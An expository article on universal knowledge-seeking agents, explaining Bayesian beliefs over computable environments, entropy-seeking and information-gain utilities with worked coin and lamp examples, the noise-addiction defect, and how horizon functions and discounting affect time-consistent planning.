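# How the planning horizon shapes universal knowledge-seeking agents

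## What a universal knowledge-seeking agent is

A universal knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of an ideal agent whose only goal is to find out which world it is in. It collects no rewards. It prefers actions from which it will probably learn more about its surroundings, and it plans its whole course of action on that basis. The agent is called "universal" because it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist then at AgroParisTech in Paris, developed the model between 2011 and 2013, partly with Mark Ring, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter.

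The model belongs to universal artificial intelligence, a branch of theory that grew out of Hutter's work from 2000 onwards. In *AIXIjs*, a website of interactive demonstrations, Aslanides describes the field's guiding question as roughly how a rational agent would behave if it assumed almost nothing about its environment and had unlimited computing power. The answers are definitions and theorems about what an ideal agent with a certain goal would do. They mostly don't address how to build one.

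### Actions, observations and environments

At each step, the agent outputs an action from a fixed set, and its environment returns an observation from another fixed set. For a robot, the action might be a motor command and the observation a camera image. The history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and it is the only information the agent has.

An environment here is a rule that produces observations in response to an agent's actions. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a deterministic environment as a function that maps the history and the latest action to a single next observation. A stochastic environment instead gives a probability for each possible observation. In both kinds, the next observation can depend on the entire history, so a door can open because the agent pressed a button ten thousand steps earlier.

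That generality makes learning much harder. Most work in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, assumes that the next observation depends only on the last observation and the latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) points out that the usual algorithms for such environments rely on visiting every situation several times. A universal agent cannot rely on this because its history only grows, nobody resets the world, and some actions cannot be undone.

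The agent also does not know which rule governs its own world. It considers a set of possible worlds, called its environment class, which for a universal agent contains every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter call the reason for this choice philosophical. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute anything that is intuitively computable. Applied to physics, the thesis suggests that the universe is computable, perhaps with some random noise. If so, the class should contain the true world. The standard proofs assume that it does, so someone who rejects the idea that the universe is computable has a reason to doubt how widely the theory applies.

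### Beliefs about which environment is true

The agent represents its beliefs as weights on the environments in the class, and these weights add up to one. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the observation, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to one again. To predict what comes next, the agent uses the mixture, which is the average of the environments' predictions, weighted by their current weights.

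What an agent can learn depends on its actions. Suppose that an agent can press a button or wait, and then sees a lamp that is either lit or dark. In environment A the lamp never lights, in B it lights whenever the agent presses, and in C each press lights it half the time. Waiting leaves the lamp dark in all three. The agent starts with weights of 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C, so the mixture gives a press a 3/8 chance of lighting the lamp (1/4 from B and 1/8 from C). If the lamp lights, the weight of A drops to zero, B rises to 2/3 and C to 1/3, and the chance of light on the next press rises to 5/6. If the agent had waited instead, its weights would not have changed, because the lamp stays dark after a wait in all three environments.

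*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses a version of this framework in which every environment is a deterministic program. A program is consistent with a history if, given the history's actions as input, it outputs exactly the history's observations. The agent updates by discarding every program that is inconsistent with its history so far. In the paper, ρ(q) is the starting weight of a program q, and ρ(h) is the total starting weight of the programs consistent with a history h.

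The usual choice of starting weights goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964. His universal prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Simple worlds start with much more weight than complex ones, but every computable world starts with some, so evidence can still raise the weight of an unlikely one.

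Some programs stop producing output after a finite number of steps, and no algorithm can exclude them all in advance. As a result, the agent's predicted probabilities add up to slightly less than one. Some theorists interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument for that interpretation and consider it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next.

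### How the agent plans

Beliefs alone do not settle what to do. For that, Ring and Orseau define one general agent, and obtain several particular agents from it by changing what the agent values and when. Two equations, each of which refers to the other, give the value of an action and the value of a history:

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

Here h is a history, either real or imagined by the agent while planning, and |h| is its length in steps. The expression ha means h followed by the action a, and hao means ha followed by the observation o. The subscript t is the time at which the agent makes its decision, and it stays fixed while the agent looks ahead. The mixture assigns probability ρ(o | ha) to observing o after ha. The utility function u assigns each history a number for how much the agent values it. The horizon function w(t, |h|) is the weight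 that an agent deciding at time t gives to utility at time |h|.

In the upper equation, the value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to. In the lower one, the value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. The calculation therefore forms a tree that alternates between averaging over observations and choosing the best action, extending as far ahead as the horizon function assigns any weight. Infinite horizons require a limit and weights that shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite. The agent takes the action with the highest value, receives a real observation, and repeats the calculation from the next step. The tree grows quickly, and with only two actions and two observations, looking ten steps ahead already covers about a million histories.

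In the lamp example, suppose the utility is 1 for every step at which the lamp is lit, and the agent looks two steps ahead, weighting both equally. The first press has a 3/8 chance of producing light. If it does, the next press has a 5/6 chance. If the lamp stays dark, A's weight rises to 4/5, B is ruled out, and the next press has only a 1/10 chance. The value of pressing now is 3/8 × (1 + 5/6) + 5/8 × 1/10 = 3/4. Waiting first and pressing afterwards is worth 3/8, so the agent presses. At each branch, the calculation uses the beliefs the agent would hold by then, so the plan accounts for the agent's future learning.

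### AIXI, and why Orseau dropped the rewards

The recursion describes AIXI if the utility of a history is its latest reward and the starting weights are those of the universal prior. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, and it remains the field's reference point. AIXI's observations include a numerical reward supplied by the environment, and AIXI acts to maximize its expected total reward.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The importance of this optimality is open to dispute. Leike showed that an unlucky or hostile choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concluded that a measure of intelligence that depends so heavily on the prior is subjective.

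Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, also objects that AIXI depends on a "teacher" who decides what deserves a reward. Such an agent is not fully autonomous, because its task is undefined until someone else sets up the reward signal.

Orseau's other complaint came from a result he had proved himself. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would, on average over time, come to perform as well as possible in every computable environment. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that it does not. He extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior, so neither a longer horizon nor a better prior solves the problem. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

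A reward-maximizing agent can stop exploring too soon. Trying an unfamiliar action usually means giving up a reward that the agent could have had for certain. After enough disappointing trials, the agent expects to gain less from another trial than it would give up, so it keeps to the behaviour it knows. If the neglected action would have led to high rewards from then on, the agent never finds out, because it could only learn this by taking the action. AIXI can make this mistake because its actions affect what it observes, whereas Solomonoff's predictor observes the same sequence whatever it predicts.

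Orseau removed the competing goal. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, he explained that for a knowledge-seeking agent "exploration is exploitation". A reward-seeker must divide its time between using what it knows and finding out more, while a knowledge-seeker only has to find out more. Orseau described the new agent as halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. It acts on the world, as AIXI does, but it does so to gain the understanding that a predictor such as Solomonoff induction acquires passively.

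Removing the conflict does not guarantee that the agent explores well. It still has to choose what to investigate and in what order, and it can still ruin its chances of learning later. Orseau's 2011 paper therefore includes a proof that the agent's value approaches the best achievable, but only for a certain class of horizon functions.

### How the idea developed

Orseau and Ring introduced the knowledge-seeking agent in two papers at the 2011 conference on Artificial General Intelligence. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* dealt with agents that can alter their own code. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* added a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and compared a knowledge-seeker with agents that pursue rewards, goals or correct predictions. The work won the conference's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. Ring and Orseau present their claims as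 "statements" supported by informal "arguments", and offer proofs only where they can.

Orseau described the agent more fully later in 2011, in the paper with the convergence proof, which he presented at the conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory. A journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), followed. This original design, the entropy-seeking agent, prefers observations that it considers improbable. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that it works only in deterministic worlds. Where there is real randomness, the agent may mistake noise for information, so it could keep watching static on a detuned television forever.

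Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. Their information-seeking agent, KL-KSA, values changes in its beliefs about which environment is true, so it does not seek out pure noise. They showed that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. Their experiments used toy problems, and the main support for the design is mathematical.

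Later theorists have mostly treated these agents as part of a larger class. For example, Wyeth and Hutter developed a general account of AIXI-like agents with arbitrary continuous utility functions, which includes knowledge-seeking agents as special cases. They remark that Orseau had hinted at such a class with his general agent but had not worked it out rigorously.

### What an impossible agent can teach

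Nobody can run any of these agents in full, because the universal prior involves every possible program and no computer can work out exactly which of them fit the evidence. Leike showed that even a program free to keep revising its answer forever would not, in general, settle on AIXI's choices, although such a program could settle on choices almost as good. People have built much cruder approximations, such as MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the universal prior with a manageable class of models and samples possible futures instead of examining them all.

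Ring and Orseau defend the use of incomputable agents, arguing that only these can be guaranteed to find the best strategy, which helps in thinking about the limits of computable ones. Incomputable agents also help in studying how goals shape behaviour. When a real system does something strange, the cause may be a poor model of the world or too little computing time. An ideal agent has neither limitation, so if it walks into danger or refuses to explore, the explanation must lie in its goal, its starting beliefs or its horizon.

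The basic setting is also idealized in that the agent's reasoning takes place outside the world it reasons about, so nothing in that world can damage or edit that reasoning. Ring and Orseau call this assumption unrealistic and relax it in the second half of their paper. A result about the ideal agent is at best a guide to what a physical machine with the same goal would tend to do.

The planning recursion contains two choices, the goal and the horizon function, and Ring and Orseau's agents differ in both. Discussions of knowledge-seeking agents tend to concentrate on the goal, but the horizon also affects what an agent does. For example, two agents with the same beliefs and the same desire for knowledge could stand beside a drawer that holds a single note, twenty steps from a library. If the first agent's horizon function gives weight only to the next five steps, it opens the drawer. If the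 second agent's weights reach forty steps ahead, and it cannot do both, it goes to the library and accepts that it will learn nothing on the way.

Formal results also suggest that the horizon matters. Lattimore and Hutter found that whether any reward-seeking agent can learn to perform well on average in every deterministic computable environment depends on how far ahead it looks. Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) includes the horizon in its statement of the problem. The utility function determines what counts as knowledge, and the horizon function determines when the agent has to acquire it. The choice of horizon can change an agent's behaviour as much as the choice of utility function does.

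## How the agent scores information

A knowledge-seeking agent gets no rewards, so it has to compute the utility u(h) of a history from its own beliefs. Theorists have proposed several formulas for this utility. The formulas lead to similar behaviour in worlds without randomness, but some of them make the agent watch noise forever when there is any.

### Preferring improbable histories

Ring and Orseau's agent uses the simplest formula, minus the probability of the history:

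u(h) = −ρ(h)

As before, ρ(h) is the total starting weight of the deterministic programs consistent with h, so it falls whenever an observation contradicts some of them. An improbable history therefore rules out many possible worlds. The utility starts at −1 and rises towards 0 as the agent learns.

Suppose one of eight boxes contains a coin, and the agent gives each box a weight of 1/8. It can open one box or put four of them on a scale. If it opens a box, it finds the coin with probability 1/8 and keeps 1/8 of the weight. Otherwise it keeps 7/8. The expected utility is −(1/8 × 1/8 + 7/8 × 7/8), or about −0.78. Weighing four boxes removes half of the weight whatever the result, so its expected utility is −0.5 and the agent uses the scale. Opening a box and finding the coin would have been a better outcome, but the agent can only choose its action, not what it observes. In effect, it prefers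 actions whose results it cannot predict.

Orseau then developed the entropy-seeking agent, which has two versions. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives the "square" version the utility −ρ(h), as above, and the "Shannon" version the utility −log ρ(h). Aslanides explains that the names come from the averages the agent computes when it plans. The average of −ρ(h) over the possible observations is minus the sum of their squared probabilities, and the average of −log ρ(h) is their Shannon entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability.

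With logarithms to base 2, the Shannon utility is measured in bits. An observation with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the surprise of a history is the sum of the surprises of its steps.

The two versions can rank actions differently. For example, one action might have two equally likely results, while another has one result with probability 3/4 and sixteen rare ones that split the remaining 1/4 equally. The square agent prefers the first action (−0.5 against about −0.57), but the Shannon agent prefers the second (about 1.81 bits against 1 bit) because each rare result would be worth 6 bits to it.

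### Measuring the change in beliefs

Surprise measures learning only if every surprising observation rules something out. KL-KSA, the information-seeking agent, looks at the agent's beliefs directly. Let b(ν) be the agent's current weight on an environment ν. The entropy of those beliefs is

Ent(b) = −Σ b(ν) · log₂ b(ν)

where the sum runs over all environments in the class. The entropy is 3 bits for the eight boxes at the start, and 0 once the agent knows where the coin is. Aslanides and colleagues define the utility of KL-KSA as the information gain, meaning the entropy of the beliefs before an observation minus their entropy after it.

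To choose an action, the agent needs the gain it should expect before it sees the result. Bayes' rule gives this quite directly. When the agent observes o, the rule multiplies each environment's weight by ν(o)/ρ(o), where ρ(o) is the mixture's probability for o. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of times the weight has doubled. If ν is the true environment, its weight will on average double this many times:

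KL(ν ‖ ρ) = Σₒ ν(o) · log₂ (ν(o) / ρ(o))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ν and the mixture, from which KL-KSA takes its name. It is zero if the environment and the mixture make the same prediction, and positive otherwise. The agent doesn't know which environment is true, so it averages over them according to its beliefs:

expected information gain = Σ b(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ρ)

The two definitions agree because entropy is the average of −log₂ b(ν) over the environments that might be true. An expected fall in entropy is therefore an expected rise in the logarithm of the true environment's weight. By either definition, an action is informative if the environments that the agent still considers plausible make predictions that differ from their average.

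Splitting the logarithm gives a third form, which is the easiest to calculate with:

expected information gain = Ent(ρ) − Σ b(ν) · Ent(ν)

Here Ent(ρ) is the entropy of the mixture's prediction of the next observation, and Ent(ν) is the entropy of a single environment's prediction. The first term is the surprise the agent expects. The second is the surprise it would still expect on average if it knew which environment it was in. Aslanides and colleagues distinguish two sources of unpredictability, which they call uncertainty and noise. An entropy-seeking agent values both, while KL-KSA subtracts the noise.

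The lamp from the previous section shows the difference. The agent gives weight 1/2 to environment A (a press never lights the lamp), 1/4 to B (a press always does) and 1/4 to C (a press does so half the time). Under the mixture, a press has a 3/8 chance of lighting the lamp, so the expected surprise is 0.95 bits. A and B have no noise, while C has 1 bit and a weight of 1/4, so the average noise is 0.25 bits. Subtracting this from the expected surprise leaves an expected information gain of 0.70 bits. Waiting yields no information, since the lamp stays dark in all three environments.

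If every environment in the class is deterministic, the noise term is zero, so KL-KSA assigns each course of action the same value as the Shannon agent does.

### Three coins

Now give the agent a coin to toss.

The first coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent considers both equally likely. The mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the first toss carries 1 bit of surprise. Either coin would always land the same way, so the toss also yields 1 bit of information. After that, the agent knows which coin it has, so further tosses are worth nothing to either kind of agent.

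The second coin is fair, and the agent knows it. Each toss still carries 1 bit of surprise, because knowing that a coin is fair does not help predict how it will land. But the agent considers only one environment possible, so its beliefs cannot change and the information gain is always zero.

The third coin lands heads with a probability of either 3/4 or 1/4, and again the agent considers both equally likely. The mixture's prediction is 1/2, so the surprise is 1 bit. Each of the two possible coins has an entropy of 0.81 bits, which leaves an information gain of about 0.19 bits. If the toss comes up heads, the agent raises its weight on the first possibility from 1/2 to 3/4, and its prediction of heads on the next toss to 5/8. The expected gain from the second toss is about 0.14 bits, and from the third about 0.11 bits. The agent therefore expects to learn a little under half of the available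 1 bit from three tosses, and each later toss adds less.

| Coin | Surprise, first toss | Information gain, first toss | Surprise per toss in the long run | Total information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads or two tails | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Fair, and the agent knows it | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Heads with probability 3/4 or 1/4 | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits | approaches 1 bit |

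On the first toss, the Shannon agent gives all three coins the same score. The square agent does too, scoring each at −0.5. In the long run, both agents would choose the second coin, though there is nothing to learn from it.

### Hooked on noise

Orseau illustrated this defect with the detuned television. In the same interview with MIRI, he remarked that one could well regard such an addiction to noise as a kind of self-delusion. More knowledge does not fix the defect, because static remains unpredictable even to an agent that understands it perfectly. An entropy-seeking agent will therefore keep watching even if it is certain that the static is meaningless.

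Aslanides tested this in a simulation titled "Hooked on noise", using a small maze on a 10 × 10 grid. Aslanides and colleagues describe the noise source as a tile that produces uniformly random observations from a large set. With enough possible observations, each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to see by exploring. Both entropy-seeking agents got stuck on the noise and did not explore, and their scores were almost indistinguishable. KL-KSA explored the maze normally. The noise source was designed to trap the entropy-seeking agents, so the experiment mainly confirms that the agents follow their definitions.

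The 2017 experiments are a better test, because their noise came from an ordinary part of the maze. One tile held a dispenser that paid a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, and it saw only which adjacent tiles were walls. Aslanides and colleagues ran each agent 50 times and measured the fraction of the maze it explored. The agents planned six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99, and estimated the value of each action from 600 sampled futures. Knowledge-seekers don't value the reward, but the random payments are a source of noise. To an agent that knows the payout rate, the dispenser is like a coin of known bias, and its payments carry an average of 0.81 bits of surprise per step but no information about the maze.

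In one set of runs, the agent knew the maze layout and the payout rate, but not which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. Once the dispenser paid out, the agent had nothing left to learn. The square and Shannon agents stayed on that tile from then on, because its payouts were the only thing still unpredictable. KL-KSA then valued all actions equally and moved at random, which is why it explored slightly more of the maze than the others.

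In the other runs, the agents also had to learn which tiles were walls and how often any dispenser gave a reward. All three explored more, and KL-KSA far outperformed the other two. In one run, it found the dispenser within 36 steps, left it to continue exploring, and had covered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It still gained information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit improved its estimate of what they would do.

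The results for the Shannon agent call for some caution. The planning method requires the highest and lowest utility the agent could receive. The square agent's utility always lies between −1 and 0, and KL-KSA's cannot exceed the entropy of its starting beliefs. The Shannon agent's utility is surprise, which has no upper limit, so Aslanides and colleagues had to choose one arbitrarily. That choice cannot fully explain why the Shannon agent got stuck, since the square agent needed no such choice and got stuck in the same way.

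### When the probabilities do not add up to one

Like noise, missing probability of the kind the universal prior leaves can mislead an entropy-seeking agent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, constructed a small example in which the missing probability makes the agent avoid knowledge.

The agent looks one step ahead and gives each of two environments a weight of 1/2. If it takes action α, the first environment returns the observation 0 with probability 0.1, and the second returns the observation 1 with probability 0.1. If it takes action β, both return 0 with probability 0.5, so only α can distinguish between them. In all remaining cases, the environment ends and the agent observes nothing.

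The mixture gives each of the two observations after α a probability of 0.05. The Shannon agent therefore values α at −2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05, or about 0.432 bits. It values β at −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5 bits. It therefore chooses β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. β scores above zero only because half of its probability is missing, which the agent counts as information.

The remedy is to normalize the mixture by rescaling its predictions at every step so that they add up to one. After α, each of the two observations then has probability 1/2 and is worth 1 bit, while after β the observation 0 is certain and worth nothing. Leike and Hutter use the normalized mixture to define both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent, and they show that it predicts just as well as the original and is no harder to approximate. The drawback in this example is that the normalized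 agent ignores the 90% chance that α ends its world.

An information-seeking agent would take α even without the correction, because the unnormalized mixture and the divergence formula give α a value of 0.1 bits and β a value of 0. The counterexample, at least in this form, therefore applies only to scoring by surprise.

### How gains add up over time

To value a sequence of actions, a planner must combine the information gains from different steps. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) proves that expected information gains can be added. The gain an agent expects from its next two actions equals the gain it expects from the first, plus the average of what it will then expect from the second. The proof relies on the fact that the weight a Bayesian agent gives to an environment now equals the average of the weights it might give to that environment after its next observation.

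This lets the agent treat information gain as a utility in the planning recursion. An action that gives the agent no information can still be the best one if it leads to a place where there is more to learn.

The rule holds only for expectations. Sun and colleagues measure each gain as the divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones, which can never be negative. Suppose the third coin comes up heads and then tails. The first toss moves the agent's beliefs from 1/2 to 3/4, a gain of 0.19 bits. The second moves them back to 1/2, which counts as a further gain of 0.21 bits. The sum is 0.40 bits, although the agent has learned nothing overall about the coin. In a simulation with 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes, Sun and colleagues found that the sum of the single gains kept rising while the distance from the starting beliefs went up and down, and the gap between the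 two became large.

KL-KSA's utility, the fall in entropy, behaves differently. The second toss in this example raises the entropy again and scores −0.19 bits, so the total is zero, as it should be. A single observation can have negative utility, but the gains now add up exactly along every history, because the entropy after one step is the entropy before the next. All the intermediate terms cancel:

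total information gain = Ent(starting beliefs) − Ent(current beliefs)

Because entropy is never negative, the total can never exceed the entropy of the starting beliefs, no matter how long the agent runs or how well it chooses its actions.

The agent has a limited amount to learn, because it cannot learn the same thing twice. This is the most important fact about information gain for understanding the effect of the horizon. The total is 3 bits for the eight boxes, 1 bit for the first and third coins, and about 6.6 bits for the maze with 100 possible dispenser locations. The limit also caps the value of any tool that helps the agent investigate. An entropy-seeking agent has no such limit in a noisy world, because the coin known to be fair gives 1 bit of surprise on every toss, forever.

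The agent may not be able to resolve all the uncertainty measured by the entropy of its prior. Two environments could differ only in what happens after an action that the agent can no longer take, or they could produce the same observations whatever it does. In either case, no experiment would show the agent which of the two it is in.

### When the stock is infinite

The limit is useful only if the entropy of the starting beliefs is finite, and for the universal prior it isn't.

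An environment that starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ can double its weight at most n times before the agent is certain of it. So in any particular computable world, the agent's belief in the truth can rise by only a finite number of bits. But the entropy of the prior is the average of n over all the worlds the agent considers possible, and that average can be infinite if large values of n are common enough, even though each n is finite.

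The universal prior has infinite entropy. A computable prior can give the k-th environment in a computable list of different environments (starting from k = 2) a weight proportional to 1/(k · (log k)²). These weights have a finite sum but infinite entropy. The universal prior gives every environment on the list at least a fixed fraction of its weight under this computable prior, so its entropy is also infinite. The agent therefore expects to learn an infinite amount about which environment it is in, even though the amount it can actually learn is finite.

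Much simpler worlds can have the same problem. Sun and colleagues consider a coin whose probability of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The expected information from T tosses grows without limit, but only in proportion to log T. Going from a thousand tosses to a million teaches the agent about as much as the first thousand did.

An agent can keep its values finite by giving weight only to a limited number of future steps. Leike and Hutter define both kinds of knowledge-seeker this way, with a finite lifetime that may depend on the current time. If there are k possible observations, one step yields at most log₂ k bits in expectation. An agent with 16 possible observations can therefore expect at most 4 bits per step, or 400 bits over the next hundred steps.

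Discounting also keeps the agent's value finite. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same agent's value can never exceed 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400 bits, even if it looks infinitely far ahead. Sun and colleagues interpret the discount factor as the agent's chance of being allowed to continue after each step. They warn that discounting can fail if the number of possible observations is unlimited. In their example, an agent chooses from a growing collection of slot machines, and later machines have so many possible outcomes that the information available from one pull grows faster than any constant discount factor can shrink it. Universal agents avoid this problem because their set of observations is fixed and finite.

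The last option is to change the agent's starting beliefs. Squaring every weight in the universal prior and rescaling the results makes the entropy finite. Every computable world keeps some weight, although complex ones start with much less than before. Lattimore proved in 2013 that if a prior has finite entropy, the information-seeking value stays finite over an infinite future. Orseau and colleagues define KL-KSA for arbitrary priors, and for the class of all stochastic computable environments they use a prior based on Solomonoff's, so their design permits this solution as well as the other two. Changing the prior would not help an entropy-seeking agent, which always needs a horizon because it can get unlimited surprise from repeatedly tossing a single fair coin.

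KL-KSA with a finite-entropy prior could in principle weight all future steps equally, without a horizon. But it would then have no reason to act soon. Tossing the coin that has either two heads or two tails is worth 1 bit now and would still be worth 1 bit after a million steps. At every step, the agent would be indifferent between tossing the coin and waiting, so it could put off the toss forever.

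## Ways of setting the horizon

Only some horizon functions give a knowledge-seeking agent a reason to learn now instead of later. Some horizon functions make the agent change its plans even when nothing unexpected has happened, so it may keep postponing something it intends to find out and never do it.

### Five horizon functions

In the planning recursion, w(t, k) is the weight that an agent deciding at time t gives to utility at time k. The observation that follows its next action arrives at k = t, the one after that at k = t + 1, and so on. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choices, which depend only on the weights' relative sizes.

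A fixed lifetime ends at a set date T:

w(t, k) = 1 if k ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

When the horizon ends at a fixed date, the agent looks less far ahead as it ages. On its last step, it considers only the next observation. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) point out in *General Time Consistent Discounting* that this horizon requires knowing the agent's lifetime in advance and makes questions about the agent's long-run behaviour meaningless.

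A receding window moves with the agent:

w(t, k) = 1 if k − t < H, and 0 otherwise

With H = 10, the agent counts the next ten observations, and one step later it again counts the next ten. Ring and Orseau gave their reward-maximizing agent a horizon of this kind, but their knowledge-seeking agent puts all its weight on one step:

w(t, k) = 1 if k − t = m, and 0 otherwise

The agent's utility, −ρ(h), measures everything it has learned since it started, so adding this utility up over several steps would count an early discovery again at every later step. With a single weight at time t + m, the agent tries to know as much as possible by then and does not care what it knows at any other time. KL-KSA's utility covers only the latest step, so it needs a window to get the same effect. The gains from the next ten steps, for example, add up to the total fall in entropy over those steps, so an agent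 that weights them equally cares only about how much it will know at the end.

Geometric discounting multiplies the weight by a constant factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

w(t, k) = γ^(k − t)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the weights on successive time steps are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses γ = 1/2, which makes it favour short routes to its goal. Comparisons between their agents therefore reflect differences in horizon as well as in goal.

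Power-law discounting attaches the weights to dates, counted from the agent's first step:

w(t, k) = k^(−β), with β > 1

The agent's current age t affects how the weights compare, even though it does not appear on the right-hand side. With β = 2, an agent on its first step weights the second step a quarter as much as the first. At age 1,000, it weights the next step 99.8% as much as the current one. The weights 1/(k(k + 1)) behave almost the same way as those for β = 2, and their sums are easier to calculate.

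### How far an agent effectively looks

Geometric and power-law weights never reach zero, so strictly speaking these agents look infinitely far ahead. A more useful measure is the effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining weight falls below a chosen small fraction of the total, such as 1%.

With geometric discounting, the share of the weight that remains after n steps is γⁿ, regardless of the agent's age. This share falls below 1% after 44 steps for γ = 0.9, after 459 steps for γ = 0.99, and after 4,603 steps for γ = 0.999.

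With weights 1/(k(k + 1)), the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the intermediate terms cancel in the sum from time t onwards, leaving a total of 1/t. After n steps, the remaining weight is 1/(t + n), which is a share t/(t + n) of that total. This share falls to 1% at n = 99t, so the effective horizon is 99 steps at age 1 and 99,000 steps at age 1,000. Weights proportional to k^(−β) for other powers β > 1 also give a horizon roughly proportional to age. It is about 9t for β = 3 and about 10²⁰⁰t for β = 1.01.

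A horizon is bounded if the effective horizon never exceeds some fixed length, however old the agent is. Geometric discounting, the receding window, the single-step weight and the fixed lifetime all give bounded horizons, but power-law discounting does not. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results beyond geometric discounting to sequences of weights that shrink faster than a geometric one. This similarly excludes power-law weights, because the ratio between neighbouring weights approaches 1.

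The 1% cutoff is a convention. With a 10% cutoff, the effective horizon for γ = 0.99 would be 230 steps. The agent still gives some weight to what happens beyond the horizon, so a reward-maximizer might act for the sake of a sufficiently large reward in the distant future. A knowledge-seeker has less reason to do so because a single observation can provide only a limited amount of information. With 16 possible observations and γ = 0.9, everything beyond the 44th step adds less than 0.4 bits in total to a plan's value. If one plan leads another by more than that after 44 steps, nothing later can reverse the agent's preference.

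### Keeping and changing plans

Because t stays fixed in the recursion, the agent plans as if it will keep choosing by today's weights. One step later, it calculates with the weights w(t + 1, k), and if its options rank differently under these, it may abandon the plan. An agent is time-consistent if this never happens. Reacting to a surprising observation does not count as inconsistency, because a full plan includes a response to every possible observation.

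People are often inconsistent in this way. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the example that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day. Economists often model such behaviour with hyperbolic discounting:

w(t, k) = 1/(1 + κ(k − t))

Suppose κ = 1, and an agent can choose between getting 2 bits of information ten steps after the next one and getting 3 bits twelve steps after it. It values the first option at 2/11, or 0.18, and the second at 3/13, or 0.23, so it plans to wait for the 3 bits. Ten steps later, the 2 bits are available immediately and worth 2, while the 3 bits are worth 3/3 = 1, so the agent takes the 2 bits.

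Lattimore and Hutter proved exactly which horizon functions prevent such reversals. An agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each time t, there is a positive number α(t) such that

w(t, k) = α(t) · w(1, k) for all k ≥ t

The ratio between the weights of any two future dates must stay the same as the agent gets older, or the agent may abandon its own plans. Suppose a later date initially counts 0.8 times as much as an earlier one, but after a while only 0.5 times as much. If the agent can have either 0.65 bits on the earlier date or 1 bit on the later one, it first plans to wait, because the later bit is worth 0.8 of an earlier one. Once the later bit is worth only 0.5, the agent prefers the 0.65 bits. Whenever a ratio changes, someone can make the agent switch by offering a choice in which the earlier gain, as a fraction of the later one, lies between the old and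 new ratios.

A fixed lifetime passes the test because all dates up to T always count equally. Geometric discounting passes because a date ten steps after another always counts γ¹⁰ times as much. Power-law weights pass because they do not depend on the agent's age. The receding window fails because a date just beyond its far edge has no weight today but gets full weight tomorrow. The single-step weight also fails because the date with the most weight now will have none one step later.

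The economist Robert Strotz had already shown in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice. Each step that passes shortens every delay by one, and the ratios between the weights stay the same only if each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) stresses that this convenient property does not prove that geometric discounting is rational. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the standard form of discounting in 1937, called his own assumptions arbitrary. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem also permits many alternatives, because any fixed schedule of weights attached to dates is consistent. For example, an agent with power-law weights on dates can look further ahead every year and still carry out its earlier plans.

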